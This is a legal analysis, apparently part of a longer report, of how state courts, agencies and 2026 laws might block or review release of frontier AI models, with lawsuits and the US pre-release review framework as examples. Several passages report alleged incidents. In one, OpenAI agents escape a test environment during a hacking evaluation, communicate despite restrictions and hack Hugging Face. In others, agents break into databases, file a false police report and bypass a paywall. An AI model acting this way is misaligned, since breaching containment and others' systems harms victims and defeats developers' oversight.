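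## Can state courts stop a developer from building or releasing a model?

Tamlyn Hunt and the collider's opponents sued in federal court and lost on standing. State courts offer another route, because Article III limits only federal judges and each state decides who may use its own courts. Some states follow the federal rules closely, while others are more relaxed. Hawaii's judges treat standing as a matter of prudence and can loosen it when justice seems to require it. Hunt cited Hawaii cases for this reason, but the federal judge could not apply them. A federal dismissal for lack of standing does not decide whether the claims are valid, so he could still take his to a Hawaii court.

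Developers keep one advantage in state court because they can ask the US Supreme Court to review a loss on a federal question such as free speech, while plaintiffs who lose on the same question may have no further appeal. In *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989), taxpayers and teachers had persuaded Arizona's highest court to strike down the terms on which the state leased public land to mining companies. The plaintiffs could not have brought that case in federal court, but the US Supreme Court let the mining companies appeal because the loss had injured them.

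The developer will often try to move the case to federal court at the start, a step called removal. It can remove a case that raises a question of federal law, or one in which the two sides come from different states. But a state government does not count as a citizen of any state, so the second ground fails when a state sues. It also fails when a defendant is at home in the state where the plaintiff filed, as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all are in California. If the plaintiff lacks Article III standing, the federal judge must send the case back, so a developer that removes a case and then argues that nobody has suffered an injury may end up in state court again.

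### Stopping a nuisance before it starts

Under the doctrine of anticipatory nuisance, state judges can forbid an activity that has not yet hurt anyone if it would become a nuisance once it went ahead. A sufficiently serious threat of harm is enough for an injunction, though not for damages.

In the best-known modern case, *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a landfill and dig up its toxic chemical waste. SCA was burying the waste above an abandoned coal mine, on 130 acres in and around the village, with permits from the state's environmental agency. The village's experts testified that the ground would sink and crack the trenches, and that the chemicals might then escape or even explode. The company's experts disagreed. The court held that when an injury is highly probable, a judge does not have to wait for it to happen.

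Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but thought "highly probable" was too strict a test for a disaster. He would have required less probability for a severe harm and more for a minor one. Plaintiffs who fear a catastrophe need this sliding scale, which federal courts have largely refused them. But Ryan wrote separately, and judges elsewhere often require near certainty.

Suppose the 20 hospitals that use the flawed scheduling program sue for nuisance. Each has a 25% chance of an intrusion, which is not "highly probable," but if the intrusions are independent, at least one hospital is almost certain to have one. Although *Summers* makes it hard to rely on this group risk in federal court, a public nuisance is a wrong to the community. A state attorney general could therefore argue that the community's risk is the one that matters, in which case the state would not have to name the hospital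 that criminals will attack.

A private plaintiff has more trouble. In California, as in most states, a private plaintiff suing over a public nuisance must show a special injury that differs in kind from everyone else's. A hospital that loses its patient records probably has such an injury, but a resident who fears that AI will kill everybody does not. California judges have also been wary of suits based on fear. In *Koll-Irvine Center Property Owners Association v. County of Orange* (1994), the owners of offices near an airport's fuel tanks complained that the tanks might explode, and the appeals court held that fear of a future injury was not enough for a private nuisance claim.

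The hospitals have 30 days, so they would need a preliminary injunction. The trial in *Wilsonville* took 104 days, and the company kept holding the waste while the appeals continued.

### California's Unfair Competition Law

The Unfair Competition Law (UCL) covers any business practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is unlawful if it breaks almost any other law, including one that gives the plaintiff no right to sue. McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, describes a suit against OpenAI in which the plaintiffs used the UCL this way, arguing that ChatGPT's empathetic, open-ended conversation amounted to practising psychotherapy without a licence.

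California courts disagree about what makes a practice unfair to the public. Some weigh the practice's harm against its usefulness, while others require the plaintiff to point to a policy already found in a statute, a regulation or the constitution. The weighing test is better for a plaintiff suing over a new danger that no legislature has addressed, although the judge must also count all of the model's benefits.

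The UCL can apply before a release because it lets a judge issue an order against anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in unfair competition. If a developer has announced a release date and the release would be unfair competition, the judge can make whatever orders are necessary to prevent it.

Standing is the harder step. Until 2004, anybody could sue under the UCL on the public's behalf, and some lawyers used the law to extract settlements from small businesses such as car repair shops. Voters then passed Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have suffered an injury in fact and lost money or property because of the practice. The measure took "injury in fact" from federal law, so *Lujan* still partly constrains plaintiffs in California courts. But the loss can be small, and a plaintiff who has one can seek an order against future conduct.

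An organisation can count the resources it spends responding to the practice. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), an association of doctors objected to an insurer's policy of penalising doctors who referred patients outside the insurer's network. The association's staff had spent 200 to 250 hours advising members and dealing with the effects, and the California Supreme Court held that this was a loss of money or property. The organisation must have spent the resources to protect a genuine mission that it already had, and resources spent preparing the lawsuit do not count.

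In the 2024 abortion-pill case, the US Supreme Court took the opposite view, ruling that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by paying to oppose a policy it dislikes. The same staff hours can therefore give an organisation standing in California state court but not in federal court.

The California Supreme Court held in 2009 that an association cannot sue under the UCL for its members' losses. The hospital association would have to rely on its own staff time, or a single hospital could sue over the money it spent replacing the scheduling program. The developer would answer that the loss must result from unfair competition, and that none has occurred before the release. The hospital could reply that building and announcing the model are business practices. The California Supreme Court does not seem to have settled this question.

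The attorney general, district attorneys and the lawyers of some large cities can sue under the UCL without having lost anything. The hospitals might do better to spend the first few days after seeing the test results persuading one of these officials to sue.

California law is also more favorable to a plaintiff who needs an order quickly. Federal plaintiffs must show that they are likely to win. In *Butt v. State of California* (1992), a school district ran out of money and planned to close its schools six weeks early, and a judge ordered the state to keep them open. The California Supreme Court said that judges should weigh the strength of the case together with the harm of waiting, so that more of one can make up for less of the other, as long as the plaintiff has some possibility of winning. This is fairly close to Posner's formula. Plaintiffs with a 5% chance of winning who face a huge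 loss would at least have an argument, although they would still have to prove that the threat is real.

A California judge who grants a preliminary injunction must also require the plaintiff to post a bond, which covers the defendant's losses up to a set amount if the order turns out to be wrong. Public bodies are exempt. If the delay might cost a developer $2 billion and the judge set the bond at that figure, a bonding company's 1% fee would be $20 million, which few nonprofits could pay.

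### Four nonprofits against five developers

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued under the UCL in San Francisco Superior Court, asking for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, and the Alliance for Secure AI. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, two OpenAI entities and two SpaceX companies. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, was New Jersey's attorney general when his office demanded the donor records in the *First Choice* case.

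The complaint opens with the July escape from OpenAI's protected environments. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs then say the companies were investigating thousands of other autonomous attacks, and describe some of them. They allege that OpenAI's agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and got into an Australian government health database. They also allege that Anthropic's models gave a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach vote counts from the State of Georgia.

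The plaintiffs also quote the heads of AI companies. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and that there would be great companies in the meantime. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%. They also cite a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

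These quotations make a striking introduction but are uneven as evidence. A judge can generally admit a company's own statements against it, which spares the plaintiffs an expert on that point. But Altman made his remark before he ran OpenAI, and Amodei's figure covers the whole future of AI and all its developers, so it does not measure how much danger Anthropic's next model adds. A developer's estimate of what one model can do to one kind of hospital software, like the one in the hospitals' case, would be much more useful in court.

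Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves, trying to build AI that equals human intelligence or exceeds it (superintelligence), and deploying systems that could cause a catastrophe, break into other people's computers or get beyond their developers' control. The plaintiffs also argue that these practices are a public nuisance, which may let them use nuisance law through the UCL without showing the special injury that a nuisance claim would otherwise require.

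The hacking claim looks the strongest, because the law already forbids breaking into computers, whereas it is difficult to name a law that a company breaks just by developing superintelligence. The companies can reply that California's main anti-hacking statute punishes people who act knowingly, and that OpenAI did not mean its agents to attack anyone. That reply gets weaker with each incident, since a company that has repeatedly watched its agents break into computers has a harder time saying that it did not know.

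The nonprofits rely on the *Aetna* decision for standing. According to Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026), they say advances in AI have forced them to divert resources from work they had already planned. That claim is easier to make for a group that does other work. If a group exists to campaign about AI risk, defendants will argue that it was only doing its normal work. One plaintiff with a real loss should be enough to keep the case going.

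EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes the two court orders the nonprofits want. One would forbid the companies they are suing to develop or deploy anything more capable than the companies' most capable systems on the date of the complaint. The other would forbid the companies to use AI systems to autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable ones. As of 13 November, the companies had not responded in court and no judge had ruled.

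The freeze would be hard to enforce. A judge can't punish a company for disobeying an order without being able to tell whether it disobeyed, and no single number measures a model's capability. A new model might be better at mathematics, no better at hacking and cheaper to run. The ban on autonomous research is a little clearer, but engineers already use AI for so much of their work that the parties would constantly argue over whether the engineers or the AI directed the research.

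### Florida and the eight states

Florida started earlier and has got further. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in Highlands County on 1 June, accused OpenAI and Altman personally of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety. It blamed the product for helping mass shooters, encouraging suicides and addicting children. It brought ten claims, including negligence, defective design and public nuisance, and asked for damages, civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and an end to the deceptive practices. It did not ask the court to stop new models.

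OpenAI removed the case to federal court. WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) explains that the company relied on Florida's references to a federal law on children's online privacy. Florida had anticipated this and disclaimed every federal claim in its complaint. On 10 July it asked Cannon to send the case back and make OpenAI pay the costs of the removal. Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, reported on 14 September that she had returned it, more than three months after the state filed. A similar delay would last three times as long as the hospitals' 30 days, so they would run out of time unless the federal judge was willing to grant a temporary order in the meantime.

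Two weeks later, on 28 September, the state widened its request and asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. The attorney general, James Uthmeier, does not think the company can properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). In the same motion, Florida also asked the court to keep minors off ChatGPT, end features that prolong conversations, and limit the chatbot's human-like manner, including its use of the first person (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*).

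Florida's lawyers argue that OpenAI has already accepted the principle of government restraint. Citing Altman's public statements in favour of slowing down, they wrote, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." But an executive can want a rule for the whole industry without wanting a judge in Highlands County to apply it only to him. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company would work with states on policies for every developer.

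Florida has a much stronger legal position than the nonprofits. It doesn't need to have lost money. Its consumer statute lets it sue anyone who "is otherwise likely to violate" the law, and a separate statute lets the attorney general act against public nuisances. A judge can also excuse the state from posting a bond. Florida's case is weakest in connecting its evidence to the order it wants. Most of the June complaint concerns what ChatGPT tells its users, especially children, which an order about chatbots would fix. An order about training future models needs evidence about training, and OpenAI can object that the state did not ask for such an order when it sued.

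Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, in courts across the country. They allege that ChatGPT coached people, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the states want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values. This condition is close to a ban, because nobody has a reliable way to prove that a model shares human values. Florida's condition is milder, since a company can hire an outside overseer. Florida's motion was still pending on 13 November.

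Eight suits in several courts give the plaintiffs more chances to win such an order. If each suit had a one-in-ten chance and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one order would be 1 − 0.9^8, or about 57%. The real figure would be lower because the states make similar arguments and judges read each other's decisions, so the outcomes are not independent. But a single order against training could affect OpenAI everywhere, since the company does not train a separate model for each state.

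### What the incidents change

Before 2026, a plaintiff who wanted to stop a model in advance had to start with predictions. Hunt's complaint, for example, described many things that AI could do. The nonprofits and Florida have an advantage because they can start with what they say AI has already done.

If a judge thinks some harm has already happened, the legal question becomes whether to stop it from happening again, which is an ordinary use of an injunction. The UCL covers a company that "has engaged" in an unlawful practice, so the nonprofits do not have to rely on what the companies propose to do.

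It also involves no criminal third party. The hospitals have to persuade a judge that strangers will obtain the model and misuse it, and developers can blame those strangers, whereas nobody misused OpenAI's agents in July. *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) recounts that the company was running an internal hacking evaluation when the agents found ways to communicate despite restrictions. They went on to hack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident and Hugging Face has published its findings, so the basic facts are unlikely to be in dispute.

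The plaintiffs are asking for orders against development because the agents escaped while OpenAI was testing them. An order that took effect only on release day would have come too late.

The incidents involved intrusions, a false tip and a paywall, which is still far from the danger to everyone alive that the plaintiffs want the court to infer. A defence lawyer would say that a proportionate order after several break-ins would require the company to improve its containment. The victims also aren't the plaintiffs. Hugging Face could have sued over its own losses, with no need to count diverted staff time. It would probably have found it easier to get a narrow order about testing, but would have had less reason to ask for a freeze.

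The incidents help the hospitals mainly as background. They make it more plausible that a strong model can break into a real organisation's systems, but they do not show that the next model can exploit the scheduling program.

### How the developers are likely to answer

Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers doubt people can easily sue to prevent an AI catastrophe. Developers will first argue that the harm is speculative. This should be a good defense against claims about extinction, but it is weaker against claims about hacking.

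The developers will also dispute causation. A freeze on five American companies would not bind developers in China, and anyone could keep using the powerful models that people have already downloaded. Hunt lost partly because other companies would have kept offering similar systems. A state judge need not treat this as a question of standing, but will still hesitate to impose a very costly order that might achieve little. The plaintiffs can reply that judges regularly order one factory to stop polluting a river that others also pollute. That argument works well for attacks by a company's own agents, because each company that contains its agents prevents some attacks. It is weaker for a catastrophe that any one developer could cause.

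The most serious objection is probably that the plaintiffs want judges to act as regulators. In the Florida case *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), Miami-Dade County asked a judge to make gun manufacturers redesign their products, partly on a nuisance theory. The appeals court refused, saying that judges may not "enact" regulatory measures "in the guise of injunctive relief". OpenAI will surely quote this. Florida can answer that OpenAI runs its own models, while a gun maker no longer controls a gun after selling it, and that the plaintiff in *Penelas* was a county, not the state.

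California's appeals courts can similarly decline to hear a UCL case that would have them take over an agency's work. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), a court declined to determine whether nursing homes had enough staff, because the state's health department was better equipped to do so. The nonprofits' best reply is that no agency has the job of deciding whether a model is safe to build, so a judge who declined the case would be leaving the question to the companies. Hetzscholdt finds their evidence of danger persuasive but thinks it is much harder to show that the law lets a court suspend a whole category of technology. That seems right, though a judge who agreed with him could still order something narrower, such as outside checks on containment.

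The companies may also raise free speech objections, particularly to an order not to publish weights. Tech Justice Law, whose lawyers sue chatbot makers, rejects the idea in *Ensuring AI Safety* that AI products are protected speech and therefore beyond regulation. A judge could act on the July incident without settling that question, because breaking into a company's servers is not speech under any theory.

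Federal pre-emption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law, is a weaker defence for now. Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, and a president's policy does not override state law without an act of Congress behind it. Nuisance and consumer protection law also apply to every business. President Trump has opposed extensive regulation, and the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's AI law. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that Colorado then agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court rules on a preliminary injunction. The position could change quickly if Congress gave the subject to an agency. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), the US Supreme Court rejected a federal nuisance claim over power plants' greenhouse gases because Congress had given that problem to the Environmental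 Protection Agency. It left open whether similar state-law claims could survive.

OpenAI can also argue that it stopped voluntarily. After Florida filed its motion, Pusateri said that the company had paused training of its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. Judges seldom forbid something that has ended and is unlikely to start again, but this pause was short. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that it ran from 20 September to 1 October and that frontier training now has no live internet access. The new safeguards help the company because they bear directly on whether the events of July could happen again. The pause itself may help Florida, because OpenAI stopped for 11 days without disaster and will find it harder to argue that any court-ordered delay would be ruinous.

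### Sued for slowing down

Bot Mutiny mentions a separate case in which the plaintiffs accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

US antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and good intentions are a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers who had agreed not to bid against each other on price argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court did not allow that defence. Four AI companies that agreed to pause because racing was unsafe would be making much the same argument.

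A company that pauses alone, as OpenAI did in September, breaks no antitrust rule but risks losing ground to its rivals. A court order binding all five developers would remove much of that risk without requiring them to agree with each other, so some of the defendants have a reason to want a version of what the nonprofits are asking for. The developers could not safely arrange a joint pause themselves, and a settlement in which all five accepted the same freeze might lead to an antitrust suit.

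## What government checks exist before release, and can the public contest them?

A government agency could hold all five developers to the same condition before release without needing them to agree with one another. Its decision would also give the public something specific to challenge in court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal judge can set aside an agency decision that is unlawful or badly reasoned. Opponents of the frost bacteria and the engineered alfalfa won delays by suing agencies, without having to prove that either product was dangerous.

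American developers submit models to some government checks before release, but hardly any of these checks end in a decision that a court can review.

### What counts as a final decision

Courts normally review only a "final agency action", which the Supreme Court defined in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). The Fish and Wildlife Service had concluded that a federal irrigation project threatened two endangered species of fish, and called for keeping more water in the reservoirs. Oregon ranchers and irrigation districts, who wanted the water, sued. The government replied that the Service had only advised the agency that ran the project. The Court allowed the suit, holding that an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and either settles someone's rights or obligations or has other legal consequences. The Service's advice qualified because the project's managers risked penalties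 for killing the fish if they ignored it.

In *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), the Court let a peat company challenge an official finding that its land contained protected wetlands, partly because the opposite finding would have protected the company from government enforcement for five years. By that reasoning, the hospitals could probably challenge an official clearance that protected a developer from prosecution, but they could not challenge a test report that left the developer's legal position unchanged, however influential it was. The Act also covers only agencies. The Court held in 1992 that the president is not one, so nobody can use the Act to challenge his own orders and agreements.

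### When an agency does nothing

Challenging an agency for failing to act is harder still. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using certain drugs for lethal injections because it had never approved them for that purpose, and the agency refused. The Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review a refusal to enforce the law. It reasoned that an agency must decide how to spend limited staff and money, and that one that does nothing is not coercing anyone. Congress can override the presumption by specifying when the agency must act. The Court left open whether the presumption applies when an agency abandons its duties altogether.

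In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), a conservation group argued that the Bureau of Land Management was failing to protect federal land from off-road vehicles. The law required the bureau to keep the land suitable for Congress to protect later as wilderness. Justice Scalia, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, held that a judge can order an agency to take only a specific step that the law requires. The group lost because Congress had set a goal and let the bureau choose how to reach it. Scalia worried that judges would otherwise end up running agencies from day to day.

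The hospitals could ask the Commerce Department to test the new model and block its release if the model can break into their systems. No statute requires the department to do either, so a suit to force it to act would fail under *Norton*.

The hospitals could instead petition an agency to write a rule. The agency has to answer, and the Supreme Court held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that judges can review a refusal. But the Environmental Protection Agency took almost four years to deny the petition in that case, even though it already had legal power over car emissions. For AI models, it is unclear which agency the hospitals should petition.

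### The framework that outsiders cannot read

The main federal check is voluntary. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* reports that every major American developer lets the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release. The center has completed more than 40 assessments, some on versions with weakened safeguards so its staff can look for national security risks.

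President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in the nonprofit's suit for government records, he gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" and a voluntary framework for reviewing them. Participating developers give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access, after which selected "trusted partners" may use the model before everyone else. Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' commentary, reports that the administration had earlier considered 90 days, and that the president expressly ruled out using the order to create a compulsory licence or permit.

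Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. An agency normally has to publish a proposal and let anyone comment before it issues a binding rule.

Outsiders know the framework's contents only from leaks. People briefed at the White House told Axios, for *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), that a covered model is a closed-source one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, though the framework doesn't clearly define either of those terms. During the review, the developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the models. They asked companies to send models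 that were nearly ready for release.

The framework excludes open models, even though developers cannot switch them off after release. If the developer in the hospitals' case plans to publish its weights, the review does not apply. The White House may have wanted to avoid holding back American open models while Chinese ones spread.

A developer planning an online service could still release the model even if the government tested it for the full 30 days and confirmed that it can exploit the scheduling program. The review therefore has no legal consequence and fails the *Bennett* test. The commentary on Mondaq suggests that taking part may be nearly compulsory in practice, because a company that refuses risks its reputation and closer scrutiny from security officials. That pressure could give the developer grounds to complain, but not the hospitals.

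The hospitals might benefit more from becoming trusted partners, since they could use the model to find the flaw before criminals do, but they have no obvious way to apply. In September, *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (Axios, 2026) reported that people in the industry still did not know how to engage the government or who would review the models.

### A suit for seven pages

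Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, and sued them on 1 September. It had standing because a person whose request an agency refuses can sue without showing any other injury. Its lawyers wrote that "courts cannot review action they cannot identify." It also sought a preliminary injunction to speed up the answer, arguing that developers release new models every few weeks or months and that officials apply the secret rules again each time.

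In September the organisation narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the trusted partners, the legal authority for the program, and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software flaws. The government answered on 30 October, 84 days after the original request. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that officials listed 30 records totalling 60 pages and refused to release any. The framework takes up seven pages and a draft of the executive order another seven. The other 46 pages are 28 messages, nearly all emails, telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access. Officials said they had drawn those names from companies' confidential customer lists, so a hospital would probably have to be a developer's customer to be considered.

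Parts of this refusal look open to legal challenge. The government claims the national security exemption, which covers only properly classified information. Yet according to Protect Democracy, a White House official explained the secrecy in August by saying that the government does not have to broadcast things just because they are unclassified. Officials can sometimes classify a document after somebody asks for it, but a judge would want to know when and why they did so. The government also claims the exemption for internal deliberations, which protects drafts and advice but generally not a policy that officials have adopted and use. Its claims for presidential communications and cybersecurity information may be stronger. Judges can read the records privately and order their partial release. Bot Mutiny's account, dated 6 November, mentions no ruling.

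Under the reported terms of the framework, a developer can decline the review or ignore its results. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products. The argument is stronger if officials can punish a developer who declines, and the Commerce Department showed in June how quickly it can cut off a model.

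### Ninety minutes in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The more powerful Claude Mythos 5 went only to vetted users. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it gave any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies this as an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Protect Democracy says Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

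*Fable's Return and Fallout* traces the directive to Amazon researchers, who had used Fable 5 to get information about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic replied that other companies' models could find the same flaw. On 26 June the department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, it lifted the controls on both models, ending an 18-day standoff. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

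Anthropic did not sue, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion, a San Jose company that makes AI tools for lawyers, had built its platform on Fable 5 and employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada. Thubron reports in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* that Legion wanted a judge to cancel the directive and planned to ask for a preliminary order blocking its enforcement. Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

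Unlike the hospitals, Legion could point to a dated letter that changed what Anthropic could legally do, and to a loss that had already begun. Its case would still have been hard to win, because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act. That leaves a plaintiff to argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their legal powers. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Judges seldom accept such claims. In a 2025 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court compared this kind of argument to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

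Legion dropped the suit after its access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records, so no judge decided the case. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, complained that an agency could shut off AI services "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Legion might have tried to continue under the exception for short disputes that recur, but it would have had to show that the department was reasonably likely to cut off its access again.

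Legion was contesting a restriction on a model. Someone who thought Fable 5 was dangerous would have wanted to contest the opposite decision, the commerce secretary's 30 June letter saying that Anthropic no longer needed a licence. That letter was as definite as the first, but it is much harder to sue over. The same exemption for export controls applies, and the plaintiff would have to rely on a future cyberattack by strangers, whereas Legion could rely on lost access. The June dispute therefore offers some precedent to companies that want earlier access to a model, but very little to people who want to delay its release.

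The government has also used its influence before a release. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to vetted users in late June and released them more widely in July. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls this a preview that the government mandated, while Protect Democracy believes that OpenAI negotiated it privately. Somebody might have been able to challenge a government order, but there was probably nothing to challenge if OpenAI agreed to the limit.

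### Promises with dates

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is more public than the framework, but it is no easier to enforce. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) Six companies signed it on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. At the launch, the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

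Each company agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that checks compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and release a new model the next day, before the auditor had reviewed anything, without breaking its promise.

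If a company broke the promise, the public could not ask a federal judge to enforce the Accord as an agency's decision, because the companies, not an agency, made the commitments. State consumer law may offer a little more recourse. A company that advertises an independent audit it never commissioned is arguably deceiving its customers, and a state attorney general could sue over that. To sue in California, a customer would have to show that they relied on the claim and lost money. These suits would punish the false statement and would probably come after the release.

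The audits might help the hospitals indirectly. Once a lawsuit was under way, the hospitals could request an auditor's report, and a judge would probably give it more weight than a critic's forecast.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. They regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models internally, but Californians cannot get these through a public records request.

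No official has to approve a model before its release. A developer could admit in a published report that its model endangered 20 hospitals and release the model the same day, without breaking the duty to report. Only the attorney general can seek the law's penalties. The one exception for private people is that employees who work on safety can sue if the company punishes them for raising safety concerns.

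The hospitals might still use SB 53 through the Unfair Competition Law, by treating a breach of SB 53 as an unlawful practice. A court could well allow this, because the attorney general's exclusive authority covers SB 53's civil penalties and a hospital would be asking for an injunction. Suppose the developer's framework bars the release of a model with strong hacking skills until outsiders have tested its safeguards. If the developer releases the model without that test, it breaks state law, and the judge can enforce the developer's own rule without inventing a safety standard.

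The developer has two good answers. It can change its framework, and it then has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons, which is as long as the hospitals have in total. It can also say that the danger falls short of SB 53's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. One attack on all 20 exposed hospitals, at $10 million each, would cause $200 million in damage, a fifth of the financial threshold, so the hospitals would have to show that the attack could kill or seriously injure more than 50 patients.

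In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended version, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, drops the ban and largely follows California's SB 53, though it is stricter in some respects. Developers must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, where California usually allows 15 days, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

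Private people cannot sue under the RAISE Act, and could not have under the version the legislature first passed. But that version's ban would have given the attorney general a legal test to apply to a planned release, and the hospitals a much better case to bring to her. Legislators have since proposed stronger federal and state checks, including licences and powers to block a model.

### The European Union

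The EU's AI Act comes closest to giving a regulator control over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Since 2 August 2025, developers that put such a model on the European market must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For models already on the market by then, the deadline is 2 August 2027. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

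Developers of the most capable models have more duties. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also send the Commission a safety report at about the time they release a model, but they can release it without waiting for a reply.

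The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require safeguards, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for a violation. The Commission's power to restrict a model is the closest any of these laws comes to an injunction against release.

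The public has little say in how the Commission uses these powers. Under the Act, anyone can complain to a national authority about an AI system that breaks the rules. But the Commission supervises general-purpose models, and only "downstream providers", companies that build their own AI systems on someone else's model, have a specific right to complain about those. A hospital might qualify if it had built a triage assistant on the developer's previous model, but fearing an attack would not be enough. It could still write to the Commission in the hope of prompting an investigation.

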